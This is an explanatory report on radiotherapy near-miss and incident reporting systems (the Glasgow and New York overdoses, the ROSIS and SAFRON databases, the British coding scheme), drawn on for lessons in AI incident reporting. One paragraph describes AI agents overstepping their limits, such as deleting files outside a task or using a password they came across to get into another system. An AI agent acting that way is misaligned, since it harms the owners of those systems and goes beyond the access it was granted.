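# What Radiotherapy's Near-Miss Reporting Systems Can Teach AI Incident Reporting

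## How radiotherapy goes wrong and what a near miss is

Radiotherapy treats disease, mostly cancer, with high-energy ionising radiation. About half of all cancer patients need it at some point, and it contributes to 40% of cures, according to *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a 2008 report that the Royal College of Radiologists wrote with the other British professional bodies in the field. Treatment almost always goes to plan, but when it does not, the harm can be severe. Over the past 25 years or so, clinics have built schemes through which staff report their own mistakes, including those that hurt nobody, so that other clinics can avoid them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also sometimes act in ways nobody intended, and the companies that develop them would benefit from hearing about each other's problems. To see what AI developers could copy from radiotherapy, we first need to know how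 a course of treatment works and where it can go wrong.

### A course of treatment

Most radiotherapy patients are treated with a linear accelerator, or linac, a machine that fires radiation at the tumour from outside the body. A clinical oncologist first prescribes how much radiation the tumour should absorb, measured in gray (Gy), and how many daily portions, called fractions, to split it into. The dose is split because healthy tissue copes better with small doses. Radiographers scan the patient, usually by CT, and tattoo small marks on the skin so they can position the patient the same way each day. The oncologist outlines the tumour on the scan. A planner, who may be a physicist or a specialist called a dosimetrist, then works out the direction, shape and strength of each beam.

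The linac's built-in monitor counts radiation in "monitor units", and the machine shuts off the beam when the count reaches the figure in the plan, as an inspector explained in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016), an inquiry into an overdose in Edinburgh. If that figure is wrong, the patient gets the wrong dose. Colleagues check the plan, and the settings go into a "record and verify" system, a computer that stores them and checks the machine's settings against them at each visit. The patient then comes in on weekdays, often for several weeks. In England in 2005, oncologists prescribed 1,414,192 fractions for 110,344 patients, or about 13 each.

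Errors can enter at any of these stages. *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009), a report by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends radiation safety standards, describes several. At one clinic, imaging staff selected "feet first" instead of "head first" on an MRI scanner. The images came out with left and right swapped, and the patient received a high dose to the wrong side of the brain. At another clinic, which had just changed its scanning method, treatment staff misread what the skin tattoos marked and placed a breast cancer patient 3 cm from the correct position. In a British case, someone copying a plan from paper into the computer left out the wedge, a filter that weakens part of the beam. The patient received 14 fractions without it, resulting in an overdose of roughly 135%.

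Patients cannot feel the beam, so they can seldom tell during treatment that a dose is wrong, even when it is 20% too high. Clinicians can sometimes spot an overdose of 10%, or even 5%, from the skin's reaction. An underdose leaves no such sign. It can let a tumour survive, but some tumours also survive correct treatment. At one British centre, staff misunderstood the algorithm in their planning software, and 1,094 patients received between 20% and 30% less radiation than their doctors intended. Patients do notice some things, such as a session lasting longer than usual, and the Royal College of Radiologists told centres to investigate such remarks promptly.

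Staff have also become less able to spot a wrong number from experience. With two to four plain beams, an experienced person could check the monitor units to within a few per cent by simple arithmetic. ICRP pointed out that this is not possible with intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which a computer steers 80 or more metal leaves to shape the beam.

The harm from a mistake depends heavily on whether it affects one day of treatment or all of them. If radiographers line a patient up on a mole instead of the tattoo for one fraction out of 30, the effect is lost in the ordinary variation of treatment. A wrong number in the plan does not average out, because the linac delivers it precisely and the record and verify system confirms each day that the machine matches the wrong stored figure. Daily treatment also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. The UK Health Security Agency's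 *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report*, which covers 2024 and 2025, traced 45.7% of reported events to the treatment machine stage and suggested this repetition as one reason.

### One error, three outcomes

To illustrate the terms, suppose an oncologist prescribes 40 Gy in 20 fractions of 2 Gy. The correct setting is 200 monitor units, but the planner types 220, so each fraction will deliver 2.2 Gy.

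Suppose two radiographers read the settings aloud against the plan before switching on the beam, see a mismatch and stop. This is a **near miss**, an event that could have become an incident but that somebody caught or stopped first. The term in British radiotherapy has been "good catch" since 2025. Reading the settings aloud is a **safety barrier**, a step whose main purpose is to stop an error or catch it before it does harm.

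Suppose the radiographers miss it and a physicist finds it after the fifth fraction. The patient has received 11 Gy instead of 10, and the event is an **incident** because it departed from what the oncologist intended and reached the patient. The oncologist can still lower the remaining 15 fractions to about 1.93 Gy each and keep the total at 40 Gy, after a calculation to confirm that the biological effect is the same. If nobody notices until the course is over, the patient has received 44 Gy and no fractions remain in which to correct the dose.

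The planner made the same mistake in each case, and the cases differ only in when it was discovered. Under the 2008 British definitions, the event would not have counted as a near miss if a second planner had corrected the 220 during the routine check, before approving the plan for use, because the check would have worked as intended. That rule is defensible, but it means that a department's near-miss total depends partly on where it draws the line between a routine correction and a near miss.

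The law drew the line differently. Under the British regulations of 2000, a hospital had to notify the authorities of any dose "much greater than intended", which official guidance read as 10% or more above the intended dose for a whole course, or 20% or more for a single fraction. Failure to notify was a crime. This is **mandatory reporting**, in which the law requires a report above a set threshold, mainly to hold someone accountable for the event. The 44 Gy course meets the threshold exactly, and the course that the oncologist corrected falls short of it. If the planner had typed 180 instead of 220, the law would not have required a report in any version of the case, because it covered only overdoses.

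**Voluntary reporting** covers the rest. Staff choose whether to report, usually do so for the sake of learning, and face no penalty if they don't. Most voluntary reports concern near misses. They depend on some form of **non-punitive reporting**, a rule or promise that managers will not use a report to discipline or penalise the person who made it. The Royal College of Radiologists added that staff remain accountable for their actions, and that hospitals have to balance this accountability against openness. It also recommended that people who report errors get credit for professional behaviour.

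In an **incident learning system**, staff report events, somebody analyses them, and the department changes its practice and tells staff what changed. In *Governance and reporting of radiotherapy errors*, O'Connor (2026) reviewed 42 articles, described such systems as a central mechanism of radiotherapy safety, and found that fear of blame still keeps many events from being reported.

### Glasgow, 2006

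Two accidents were a large part of the case for these systems. In January 2006 Lisa Norris, aged 15, began treatment for a rare brain tumour at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow. Her prescription was 35 Gy in 20 fractions to the brain and spine, then 19.8 Gy in 11 fractions to the tumour site.

The error arose from a software upgrade the previous May. Under the old routine, the planning computer calculated the monitor units needed to deliver 1 Gy, and staff multiplied that number by the daily dose. Under the new routine, the computer calculated the units for the full daily dose and sent them on electronically. The centre moved most treatments to the new routine but left a few on the old one, including this type of treatment, which it performed about six times a year. A junior planner let the computer calculate the units for the full daily dose, as in the new routine, and wrote the result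 on the old paper form. A radiographer then multiplied it by the daily dose again, as the form required.

That alone would have made each fraction to the head 75% too strong. A second slip on the same form reduced the excess to 67%, and a more senior planner who checked the calculation missed both errors. The patient received 2.92 Gy a day instead of the planned 1.75 Gy, for 19 fractions. BBC News' *Radiation report identifies error* (2006) put the overdose at 58%. This is consistent with the 67% daily excess, because 19 fractions of 2.92 Gy come to about 55.5 Gy, which is 58% above the 35 Gy planned for the full 20.

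She died that October. The official cause was cancer, and her parents never accepted it, as Poling (2007), in *Critical error*, reported.

In the official inquiry, the Scottish inspector Arthur Johnston named a single wrong entry on a form as the principal cause. He also found that the centre had changed its way of working without adequately analysing how this might affect patients' safety, and ICRP later noted that Scotland had less than 60% of the recommended number of radiotherapy physics staff. Even so, Johnston put most of the responsibility, and "hence any blame", on the principal planner. A planner elsewhere who read that might hesitate before filing a voluntary report.

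A near miss brought the overdose to light. The same planner made the same mistake in another patient's plan, a colleague caught it, and the centre went back and found the earlier error. The treatment had run from 5 to 31 January, according to the Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). News of the overdose broke in February, but the inquiry's full explanation came out on 27 October, almost nine months after the last incorrect fraction. Until then, another clinic halfway through a similar upgrade had little information about what had gone wrong. In June, while the inquiry was still under way, the Royal College of Radiologists convened the working party that wrote *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*. The report recommended a national voluntary reporting system. It also recommended telling centres at least the outline of a major incident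 as soon as possible, during the investigation if necessary.

STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required* reported that a patient in Edinburgh received double the intended dose in September 2015. The Scottish Government sent the same inspector to find out why.

### New York, 2005

The New York accident happened earlier but took longer to become known. In March 2005 a patient with throat cancer had four correct fractions of IMRT. A physician then wanted to spare nearby organs, so a dosimetrist copied the plan and recalculated it. The software saved the new plan's beam intensities first, then a reference image, then the instructions for the multileaf collimator, whose metal leaves shape the beam. The image failed to save. An error message appeared with an option to save the changes before the program closed. The operator accepted, and the program froze. The operator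 then seems to have forced it to quit. The database reverted to its last valid state, which included the new intensities but no leaf instructions. Seconds later the operator opened the plan on another workstation, calculated a dose and saved it.

An IMRT plan needs many monitor units because the leaves block much of the beam at any moment. With the leaves fully open, all of that radiation reached the patient, who received 39 Gy in three fractions, or 13 Gy a day. The patient in Glasgow, who had a different disease, should have received 1.75 Gy a day.

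ICRP identified four points at which somebody could have caught the error. One was at the treatment console, where staff could have seen that the leaves weren't moving. Another was the test on a phantom, a dummy that stands in for the patient, which the hospital's rules required before anyone used a new plan. Staff had tested the original plan this way, but they tested the revised one only after the third fraction, and the fault showed up immediately.

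News of the case spread slowly. ICRP's account cites a 2005 document from New York City's health department, so officials had written something about it within the year. *ICRP publication 112* (2009) gave an international professional readership a detailed account in August 2009, without naming the hospital. The wider public learned of the case only in 2010, through The New York Times. The delay mattered because the fault depended on a crash at one particular moment, and ICRP warned that a clinic's routine tests tend to miss problems that appear only when certain conditions coincide. A clinic that had never had such a crash could therefore learn of the danger only from one that had.

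### Why study near misses

Serious accidents are too rare for any one department to learn much from its own. Between May 2000 and August 2006, British departments reported 181 incidents under the regulations, and 24 of these seemed likely to harm the patient, about 3 for every 100,000 courses of treatment. Across 60 departments, that is about one such incident per department every 16 years. The true rate was probably higher, because hospitals may not have reported every incident and the regulations did not cover underdoses.

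Minor events are far more common than serious ones. The UK Health Security Agency analysed 25,831 reports for 2024 and 2025, an average of 438 per provider, and classed 97.0% of them as good catches or events of low severity. Minor events are also easier to study because nobody was harmed. There is no grieving family or public inquiry, and the people involved have less reason to keep quiet.

The Royal College of Radiologists made the case for analysing near misses with a 1931 diagram by Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, which shows 30 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every fatal accident. The argument also requires that near misses and serious accidents share causes, so that fixing the causes of near misses prevents accidents. Otherwise, a clinic could eliminate hundreds of small slips and remain just as exposed to rare fatal accidents. Heinrich's triangle cannot settle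 whether the causes are shared, because it counts events without tracing their causes. The College's working party asserted that analysing near misses yields lessons that prevent serious incidents, but offered no test of this.

Glasgow is clear evidence that accidents and near misses can share causes. One planner made the same mistake in two plans, and the only difference between the accident and the near miss was whether a checker noticed it. But this is a single case, and New York fits the pattern less well because the computer crash there was unusual. A clinic could have collected near-miss reports for years without seeing one like it.

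The second half of the New York accident, the skipped test, is a more ordinary failure. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* describes a plan that went into use without its senior check and classes it as a near miss. The patient had received 5 of 20 fractions before anybody noticed, and the plan turned out to be correct. A clinic that takes such reports seriously has some chance of repairing its checks before a bad plan comes through, whatever made the plan bad. So the assumption that near misses and accidents share causes looks safer for failed barriers than for the errors they are meant to catch, and a scheme that records only the errors would lose the more useful information.

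AI developers face the same problem most directly with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as browsing the web or running code, to pursue a given goal. Agents sometimes act in ways their operators didn't intend. One might delete files outside its task, or use a password it came across to get into another system. Often no harm follows, and the only trace is in logs that nobody outside the company can see. Many copies of one model may be working for different customers, so a fault can recur much as a wrong monitor unit setting does, but in many places at once. Like a clinic after a good catch, the developer can then fix the fault quietly, or it can write down what happened in a form that others can use, at some risk to its reputation.

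## ROSIS and SAFRON, the international databases

In 2001 a small group of European radiotherapy professionals began building the Radiation Oncology Safety Information System (ROSIS), a website where any department in the world could report incidents and clinics could read about each other's mistakes. Several European countries had for decades required hospitals to report radiotherapy incidents to the authorities, and some departments kept good records of their own, but little of this information was shared more widely. The European Society for Therapeutic Radiology and Oncology (ESTRO), a professional body with no authority over hospitals, backed the project, and a European Commission grant supported it until 2003. No law required anyone to take part, and no regulator ran the system. According to ESTRO's *About ROSIS*, authorities doubted that anyone would report to an international system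 by choice.

*Radiation Oncology Safety Information System (ROSIS)* (Cunningham, Coffey et al., 2010) describes the two online forms through which ROSIS began collecting reports in January 2003. A department first filled in a form about its machines, staff numbers, patients per year, computer links and routine checks. It then filled in another form for each event. The reporter stated the type of treatment, whether the event was an error or a near miss, who noticed it and how, how many people it involved, and what the outcome was or could have been. The reporter also described what happened, gave a cause and suggested how to prevent a repeat.

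ROSIS counted any incorrect delivery of radiation, however small, as an incident and let the department judge the size of the error. Reporters decided what qualified as a near miss. ROSIS removed identifying details and published the reports in their original wording in a searchable online database.

The founders wanted the department form to help them learn whether a clinic's equipment and staffing affect how often things go wrong and how soon somebody notices, which incident reports alone cannot show. By 2010 they still had too little information to find out.

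### The first 1,074 reports

By early 2009, 101 departments had registered with ROSIS, 70 of them in Europe and between 2 and 12 in each of five other regions. These departments treated about 150,000 new patients a year, roughly 3% of the world's radiotherapy patients. The smallest saw 50 patients a year and the largest 6,500. Between January 2003 and August 2008, ROSIS received 1,074 reports, nearly all about external beam radiotherapy.

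That comes to about 11 reports per department in more than five years, but the average probably hides large differences. Cunningham and colleagues gave no count by department, so some of the 101 may have registered and never reported anything. ROSIS held only 23 reports of errors found at follow-up, after treatment had ended. In 16 of them, staff found the error by checking patients' charts, and all 16 came from one centre, so most of what ROSIS could show about late discovery reflected one clinic's practice.

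Radiographers at the treatment machine detected 56% of the reported events. Physicists detected 9%, oncologists 8%, radiographers working at the scanner or simulator 5%, and dosimetrists 4%. Most of the remaining reports did not make clear who had noticed the event. Staff caught 258 events before treatment and 754 during the treatment stage. In 43% of reports, someone simply noticed the problem at a patient's appointment. That is about as many as three formal checks found combined: chart checks, images taken with the treatment beam, and in vivo dosimetry, which measures the dose on the patient.

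Most of these errors had begun earlier. Cunningham (2011) classified 500 of the reports in a doctoral thesis, *Radiation Oncology Safety Information System (ROSIS)*, and traced 359 to the stages before treatment. In the recent British figures, by contrast, nearly half of events arose at the treatment machine. Technology had changed a great deal in between, and the two schemes drew on different clinics and sorted events differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of where radiotherapy errors generally begin.

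In 546 of the 1,074 reports (51%), the patient received some radiation incorrectly. Where the number of affected fractions was known, 86% of reports involved three or fewer. The review also found that an average of 22% of the patient's prescribed fractions were delivered incorrectly, based on only the 199 reports that gave the full length of the course. The average can be this high even when few fractions are affected because many courses are short, and one incorrect fraction out of five is already 20%. It doesn't measure how large the error in each fraction was.

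ROSIS held at most 528 near misses, fewer than its 546 incidents. Cunningham and colleagues cited an earlier study of treatment preparation that had counted 13.8 near misses for every incident. At that ratio, 546 incidents would imply about 7,500 near misses. The researchers suggested that staff may have left a large number unreported. That would have made ROSIS less useful for testing whether near misses and accidents share causes, which could have been its most valuable use. The review noted that nobody had yet established this for radiotherapy, although a study of British railways supported the idea.

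Researchers also cannot rank clinics' checks from these reports alone. In vivo dosimetry detected only 7 events, but just 34 departments used it. Chart checks, used in 90 departments, detected about a third of all events. External audits detected none, although 69 departments took part in them. To compare the checks, researchers would need to know how often each one had a chance to catch an error and missed it.

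### SAFRON

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency of the United Nations system, started its own database, Safety in Radiation Oncology (SAFRON), in December 2012. Ola Holmberg, a member of the ROSIS group, went on to head the IAEA unit for protecting patients from radiation. With permission, the agency copied ROSIS data into SAFRON and labelled it as ROSIS data. SAFRON originally covered radiotherapy and added treatment with radioactive drugs in 2020.

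SAFRON has tighter rules for contributors. The IAEA's *SAFRON Frequently Asked Questions* allows one contributor per facility, preferably someone trained to investigate incidents. The Health Physics Society's *IAEA SAFRON Incident Learning System* (2018) explains that the facility must register and get the IAEA's approval. But anyone with a free IAEA account can search the reports.

SAFRON's reporters also do much of the sorting that ROSIS's researchers did afterwards. The form has 28 fields, according to Weintraub's dissertation, *Human Factor Associations with Safety Events in Radiation Therapy* (2020), which reproduces it. Reporters choose the step at which the event occurred from a list that the IAEA adapted from *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* and a World Health Organization document, and the causes from another list. The severity levels are based partly on dose. An error below 5% of the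 prescribed dose is minor, 5% to 10% is serious, 10% to 20% is major, and anything larger is critical. Near misses can be "potential serious" or "potential major", but there is no "potential critical" level for those that could have killed the patient.

SAFRON's most useful addition is a set of questions about safety barriers. Holmberg's *Safety reporting and learning* gives the example of a planner who uses the wrong distance from the beam source to the skin in a hand calculation. The clinic has four later chances to catch the mistake: an independent calculation, a pause before treatment, a dose measurement on the patient and a weekly chart check. The questions cover which barriers missed the error, which one caught it, and which later barrier might have caught it otherwise. If clinics answer carefully, readers learn how close the error came to going undetected, which a description of the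 slip alone would not show.

The analysis in Gershan's *Summary of events reported in IAEA database SAFRON* began with 1,685 reports filed up to December 2021. Independent chart checks were the barrier that failed most often and also the most effective at finding errors, probably because most clinics do them. Radiographers discovered almost two-thirds of the events, much as in ROSIS, but SAFRON contains ROSIS reports, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

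In return for reporting, a clinic gets charts of its own events, a comparison with the rest of the database and, since October 2015, downloadable spreadsheets. *Learning from Near Misses* (2016), an IAEA newsletter for users, examined one facility's charts. The facility seemed to have begun reporting in earnest only in 2015, and its reports included events that had reached patients but perhaps no near misses. That could prompt a manager to ask why. The comparison with other clinics is harder to use because nobody knows what they left out.

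A clinic that reports nothing can still learn from other clinics' reports. In one, a patient had cancer in the left hip. Staff had taken the bone scan with the patient face down, but treated the patient face up. Somebody misread the scan's orientation, and the clinic irradiated the right hip for two weeks, until a trainee oncologist reviewed the chart. Any clinic could read that report and check how it labels its own scans. The IAEA also recommends searching the database before adopting a new procedure or new equipment.

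SAFRON held 1,831 reports on 3 July 2024. IAEA's *Safety in Radiation Oncology (SAFRON)* lists "over 50" registered facilities but only "over 1300" reports, so both of its figures are probably old.

### What an open database gains and loses

AI developers could copy this model more easily than most. It needs no legislation, a few committed people can start it with a modest grant, and it can reach clinics in countries that have no scheme. The IAEA promises not to identify people or facilities to regulators, the media or anyone else, and regulators see only what the public can see. This promise is agency policy, which is weaker than the statutory protection that American clinics have. But even an informal promise was enough to bring in reports that authorities had doubted would come, and experts used them. ROSIS appears in *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, in ICRP's 2009 report and in the World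 Health Organization document from which SAFRON took some of its process steps.

The main weakness is that the database receives so few reports. It held 1,608 when Weintraub obtained a full copy in 2019, and had gained 223 more by July 2024. That is about 40 a year, or less than one for each of the roughly 50 registered facilities. The British national system, whose experts recode what hospitals send, handled more than 223 reports in an average week of 2024 and 2025.

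British reporting is voluntary too, so that cannot fully explain the gap. Convenience probably matters. A clinic with its own records has to describe the event again for SAFRON, through a single authorised person, and learns little new about the event by doing so. In a survey in *Radiotherapy medical physics in the Philippines*, 19 of 22 respondents worked in clinics that tracked their own incidents, but only 7 reported any to SAFRON. Many clinics had already done the difficult part, getting staff to write the event down, but did not pass the information on.

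The reports that do arrive can be unreliable. In one of Gershan's examples, a physician accidentally shifted an image, and the patient was treated about 8 cm out of position for one session. The report is graded "minor", although under SAFRON's definitions a set-up error of more than 1 cm is serious, even when no critical organ is involved. Perhaps the reporter reasoned that one session changes the total dose only slightly, which would make the event minor because the definitions overlap. Another report, of a patient 2 to 4 cm out of position for four sessions, is graded "serious". ROSIS had a similar problem with its department forms. Three departments appeared to do no regular tests on their treatment machines, but the researchers thought that these departments might have misread the question.

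Grading errors matter because researchers use the grades to select reports. In *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy*, Weintraub, Salter and colleagues (2021) studied how poor supervision and similar conditions lead to mistakes. They kept 141 of about 1,600 reports, excluding minor events and reports with no usable cause or description. They would have excluded a badly undergraded accident as minor. They rated 49% of the remaining reports as rich in detail and 18% as thin. Their best-known result, a link between inadequate supervision and uninformed decisions, had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold, partly because the sample was so small. Some links between types of error and their causes were statistically stronger.

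Anonymity made this worse because the researchers could not ask reporters follow-up questions or tell whether a few countries or departments had supplied most of the sample. The IAEA registers each contributor, so it could have avoided some of this loss by replacing each facility's name with a random code before releasing the data. Researchers could then have seen which reports came from the same facility without learning its name. A code would carry some risk, since a clinic is easier to recognise from several detailed reports than from one.

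Nobody is responsible for acting on a report, either. The IAEA lists 12 newsletters and updates between January 2015 and March 2021, on topics such as checklists and distractions, but it cannot make clinics change anything. Cunningham acknowledged in 2011 that ROSIS could do better at analysing reports and sharing lessons from them. The 2010 review gives no example of a clinic that changed its practice after reading another clinic's report. Such cases may exist, but a reader who fixes a procedure has no reason to report the change, so the people running the database cannot know whether it works.

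The problem is clearest with faults in shared software. Under the SAFRON guidance, a clinic that has had several problems with a new treatment planning system should file them under "Treatment Planning – Other" and describe them in the text. Other clinics may use the same software, but they would have to search for that entry to learn of the fault.

ESTRO has tried to fix some of this in the Radiation Oncology Safety Education and Information System (ROSEIS), the successor to ROSIS that it launched at its 2025 congress. ESTRO's *What is ROSEIS?* explains that a clinic can use the same platform for internal reporting and for sharing events with others, which should save staff from entering them twice. EU law requires radiotherapy centres to have a reporting and learning system, so centres without one now have a legal reason to use ROSEIS, which ESTRO's *Introducing ROSEIS* offers as a way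 to comply. Sharing remains voluntary. According to ESTRO's *ROSEIS User Manual* (2025), a report appears in searches only after local approval, so someone other than the reporter may review it first, though that person works at the same clinic. ROSEIS also has separate categories for software alerts and cyberthreats, which give clinics an obvious place to report planning software failures like the one in New York.

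## The British national system

Unlike ROSIS and SAFRON, Britain's national scheme includes every National Health Service (NHS) radiotherapy provider and has specialists check the clinics' coding before anyone analyses it. The scheme grew out of a need for consistent terminology. After an accident at Exeter, British centres had set up their own systems for recording errors, each with its own terms. In 2008 the Royal College of Radiologists listed 14 of these terms, including "fault", "mistake" and "exception", and warned that people used the same term with different meanings. The National Patient Safety Agency collected voluntary reports from all of healthcare in England and Wales, but it had no dedicated experts to analyse those from radiotherapy. Because centres recorded errors so differently, analysing the radiotherapy reports would have meant reading every description.

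The College proposed shared definitions, five severity levels and a code for each step of treatment. It also said the operator of a national scheme had to be independent of the bodies that enforce the law. Reports should identify the centre so that the operator could ask questions, but the operator had to keep the name in total confidence. The Health Protection Agency, a public body with radiation expertise, received funding to analyse the reports, and national reporting began in 2010. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) now runs the scheme.

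### From near miss to good catch

A revision in 2016 added safety barriers to the codes. In May 2025 UKHSA's *National patient safety radiotherapy event taxonomy* replaced the earlier versions and changed the main terms to reflect current thinking about safety. A "radiotherapy error" became a "radiotherapy event", a "causative factor" became a "contributory factor", and a "near miss" became a "good catch". In the foreword to a companion guide, UKHSA's *Advancing safer radiotherapy*, a patient representative urged the profession to move on from human error and concentrate on designing safer systems. The term "good catch" also gives some credit to the person who noticed the problem. There is no sign yet that it brings in more reports. Good catches rose by 9% in 2025, while reports of all kinds rose by 13%.

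The definition changed along with the name. The 2025 wording covers any "interception and prevention" of a potential incident and no longer excludes errors that a routine check corrects, as the 2008 definition did. UKHSA's example is still a mistake that had slipped past the standard checks, so many clinics will probably continue to exclude routine corrections. If others start counting them, good catches will appear to rise even if nothing else in the clinics has changed.

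### The five levels

The levels have kept their order since 2008. A coder chooses one by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. When the patient received radiation other than as the prescriber intended, the event is Level 1 if the clinic must notify the authorities, Level 2 if notification isn't required but the event could matter clinically, and Level 3 if neither applies. Otherwise, the event is Level 4 if it could have led to an incident and Level 5 if it could not. The counts below come from UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9*, published in August 2026.

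| Level | Name | Example | Reports, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reportable radiation incident or other notifiable event | The beam misses the target completely | 584 (2.3%) |
| 2 | Non-reportable (moderate) incident | Staff misjudge a positioning image and treat outside the clinic's tolerances, but not far enough out to require notification | 193 (0.7%) |
| 3 | Non-reportable (minor) incident | A machine fault during treatment means that the patient needs an extra image | 10,751 (41.6%) |
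| 4 | Good catch | Staff at the treatment machine notice that the positioning instructions are incomplete | 6,020 (23.3%) |
| 5 | Other non-conformance | Somebody books the wrong appointment and a routine check finds it | 8,283 (32.1%) |

Level 1 is a legal category, and many of the events in it did little or no harm. In one of UKHSA's worked examples of a Level 1 event, a breast cancer patient was on the fourth of five daily treatments when one operator put the imaging panel in the wrong place and the second operator did not check it. Staff needed three images to get a usable one, and then treated the patient correctly. In a Level 3 example, a linac broke down halfway through a prostate treatment, and the patient needed one extra scan on a second machine.

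Only 158 of the 584 Level 1 reports concerned the treatment itself, and these usually involved a single fraction. Most of the others involved planning scans or images taken to check a patient's position, which use far lower doses than treatment. Anyone who reads 584 as a count of serious injuries will badly overestimate the harm. The North American severity scale avoids this problem by grading medical harm directly.

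### Reading a submission

UKHSA asks clinics to summarise each event as a line of codes in this format: `TSRT9/ Level 4/ 13c/ 13l/ MD13nn/ CF5a/ CF2b/ D04`.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TSRT9 | Trigger code that marks a report on the English national platform as radiotherapy |
| Level 4 | Good catch |
| 13c | Where the event began: at the treatment machine (13), when staff matched the data to the patient (c) |
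| 13l | A further step that went wrong: moving the patient to the isocentre, the point on which the machine centres its beams |
| MD13nn | Method of detection: the check of images and settings just before the beam goes on |
| CF5a | Contributory factor: inadequate leadership, which includes poor supervision |
| CF2b | Contributory factor: insufficient or out-of-date written procedures |
| D04 | Type of treatment: rotational IMRT, in which the machine turns around the patient during delivery |

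UKHSA did not describe an event to go with this string, but it would fit one like the following. Two radiographers open the wrong data set for a patient and so move the couch the wrong distance. While confirming the settings before treatment, they notice a mismatch and stop. The clinic later finds that nobody was supervising them and that the written instructions were out of date.

The first pathway code marks the first thing that went wrong. UKHSA tells coders to record what happened there and leave the reasons to the contributory factors. Coders should choose the task that failed, wherever it was done, so redrawing a plan at the treatment machine counts as a planning task. Of the 213 pathway codes, UKHSA treats 56 as safety barriers. Clinics do not have to say which barriers failed, because UKHSA can work it out from the string. Here 13c and 13nn are both barriers, and the string shows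 that 13c failed, because it is recorded as a step that went wrong, and that 13nn worked, because it is recorded as the method of detection.

The string leaves out many details, such as whether the couch was 2 mm or 10 cm out of place. UKHSA therefore also asks for a written description covering the part of the body, the prescribed dose, the intended and actual doses, the size of any shift, how staff found the problem and what it meant for the patient. It asks for a separate report for each patient, so one fault that affects 20 people should produce 20 reports.

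### From the clinic to the published analysis

A report starts in the clinic's own system, where local staff review the event and add the codes. In England it then goes to the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which collects safety events of every kind for the NHS and replaced an older system in mid-2024. UKHSA obtains the radiotherapy reports from this service under an agreement with NHS England. Wales has its own platform, and providers in Scotland and Northern Ireland, along with independent clinics, send reports directly. Most clinics can therefore report through a channel their hospital already has. This probably helps explain why Britain collects so many more reports than SAFRON, which requires a separate entry.

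UKHSA received 26,182 reports for 2024 and 2025. Staff with clinical radiotherapy expertise reviewed every report at Levels 1 to 4 and a tenth of those at Level 5. They excluded 280 reports, mostly of people slipping or falling in the department, and another 71 that had no codes and too little description for staff to assign them. That left 25,831 reports.

UKHSA changed the coding of 3,134 (18.8%) of the 16,657 fully coded reports that clinics sent. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because UKHSA did not review most of the Level 5 reports. The most common correction moved events from a code for following imaging rules to a code for producing the image, so many of the changes concerned fine distinctions. Still, 18.8% is high for clinics that have shared a code book since 2008, and it makes SAFRON's inconsistent severity grades less surprising.

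Clinics had coded how they detected the event in 63.4% of reports. UKHSA staff used the written descriptions in the others to supply the missing code for a further 7,502, which raised the share to 92.5%.

A steering group made up of members from the professional bodies and a lay member reviews the biennial analysis. UKHSA also publishes a shorter analysis three times a year and a bulletin with safety advice. *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49*, which covers December 2025 to March 2026, has almost the same mix of levels as the biennial report, with 97.3% at Levels 3 to 5.

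### What the reports contain

The 25,831 reports equal 6.4 for every 1,000 attendances, compared with 5.7 in the previous two years. Both rates are estimates. UKHSA extrapolated the number of attendances, about 4.05 million, from national treatment records and assumed that each event relates to one attendance. That assumption is only roughly true for Level 5, where many reports concern bookings.

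The 97.0% of reports at Levels 3 to 5 described events with little or no effect on patients, but the Level 3 events still reached the patient. Altogether, 11,528 reports concerned incidents and 6,020 concerned good catches, or about one good catch for every two incidents. ROSIS had roughly one for one, and its researchers already suspected that many near misses went unreported. British clinics seem to underreport near misses too, despite the large number of reports they file.

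Individual providers sent between 12 and 2,242 reports. UKHSA did not adjust these totals for provider size, and some of the smallest may come from private clinics, which joined the scheme only recently, but size can hardly explain a 187-fold difference. In a September 2024 survey, all providers reported Level 1 events, but fewer than half reported every level. Differences between providers' totals therefore mostly reflect how much each chooses to report.

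The codes partly show how often a check misses an error that it should have caught, which the ROSIS researchers could not determine. Before or during treatment, staff compare an image of the patient with the planned position and approve the match. That step caught the problem in 3,149 reports and failed in 1,122. The final check on data entry, much earlier in the process, caught the problem in 488 reports and failed in 1,015.

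These figures make the later check look more reliable than it is, because UKHSA can count a failure only if somebody found the error afterwards. Several later checks can still catch a data-entry mistake, but few can catch a wrongly approved image, so some of those errors may never be found. UKHSA drew a more cautious conclusion from the same pattern, arguing that clinics rely heavily on people noticing errors late and need stronger measures earlier to prevent them.

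### Do more reports mean better reporting?

Reports rose by 16.8% between the two periods, while attendances rose by only 4.9%. UKHSA interpreted the difference as a sign of better reporting rather than more errors, but said the causes still needed examining.

The argument does rule out the explanation that clinics treated more patients. But the reporting rate is the product of two unknown numbers, the rate at which events happen and the share of them that staff report. Suppose that 20 events occur per 1,000 attendances. Staff who reported 28.5% of them would produce the old rate of 5.7, and staff who reported 32% would produce the new rate of 6.4. The rate would also rise to 6.4 if staff kept reporting 28.5% while the true number of events rose from 20 to about 22.5, so a count of reports cannot show which change occurred.

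The details of the increase only partly support UKHSA's interpretation. If staff had become more willing to report in general, reports of good catches should have risen faster than attendances, because reporting them is voluntary. But they rose by only about 5% and stayed at roughly 1.5 per 1,000 attendances, while reports of incidents that reached patients rose by 28%. More than half of the overall increase came from two codes, one for producing images at the treatment machine and one for handling unexpected events, and clinics attributed most reports under both codes to equipment or computer failure. Machines may have broken down more often, or staff may have become more willing to report breakdowns in particular, which carry little risk of blame.

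The number of cases that inspectorates passed to UKHSA also rose, by 32.0%. The law requires clinics to report these cases, so greater willingness to volunteer information should not affect the number much. Changes to the official guidance probably explain part of the rise.

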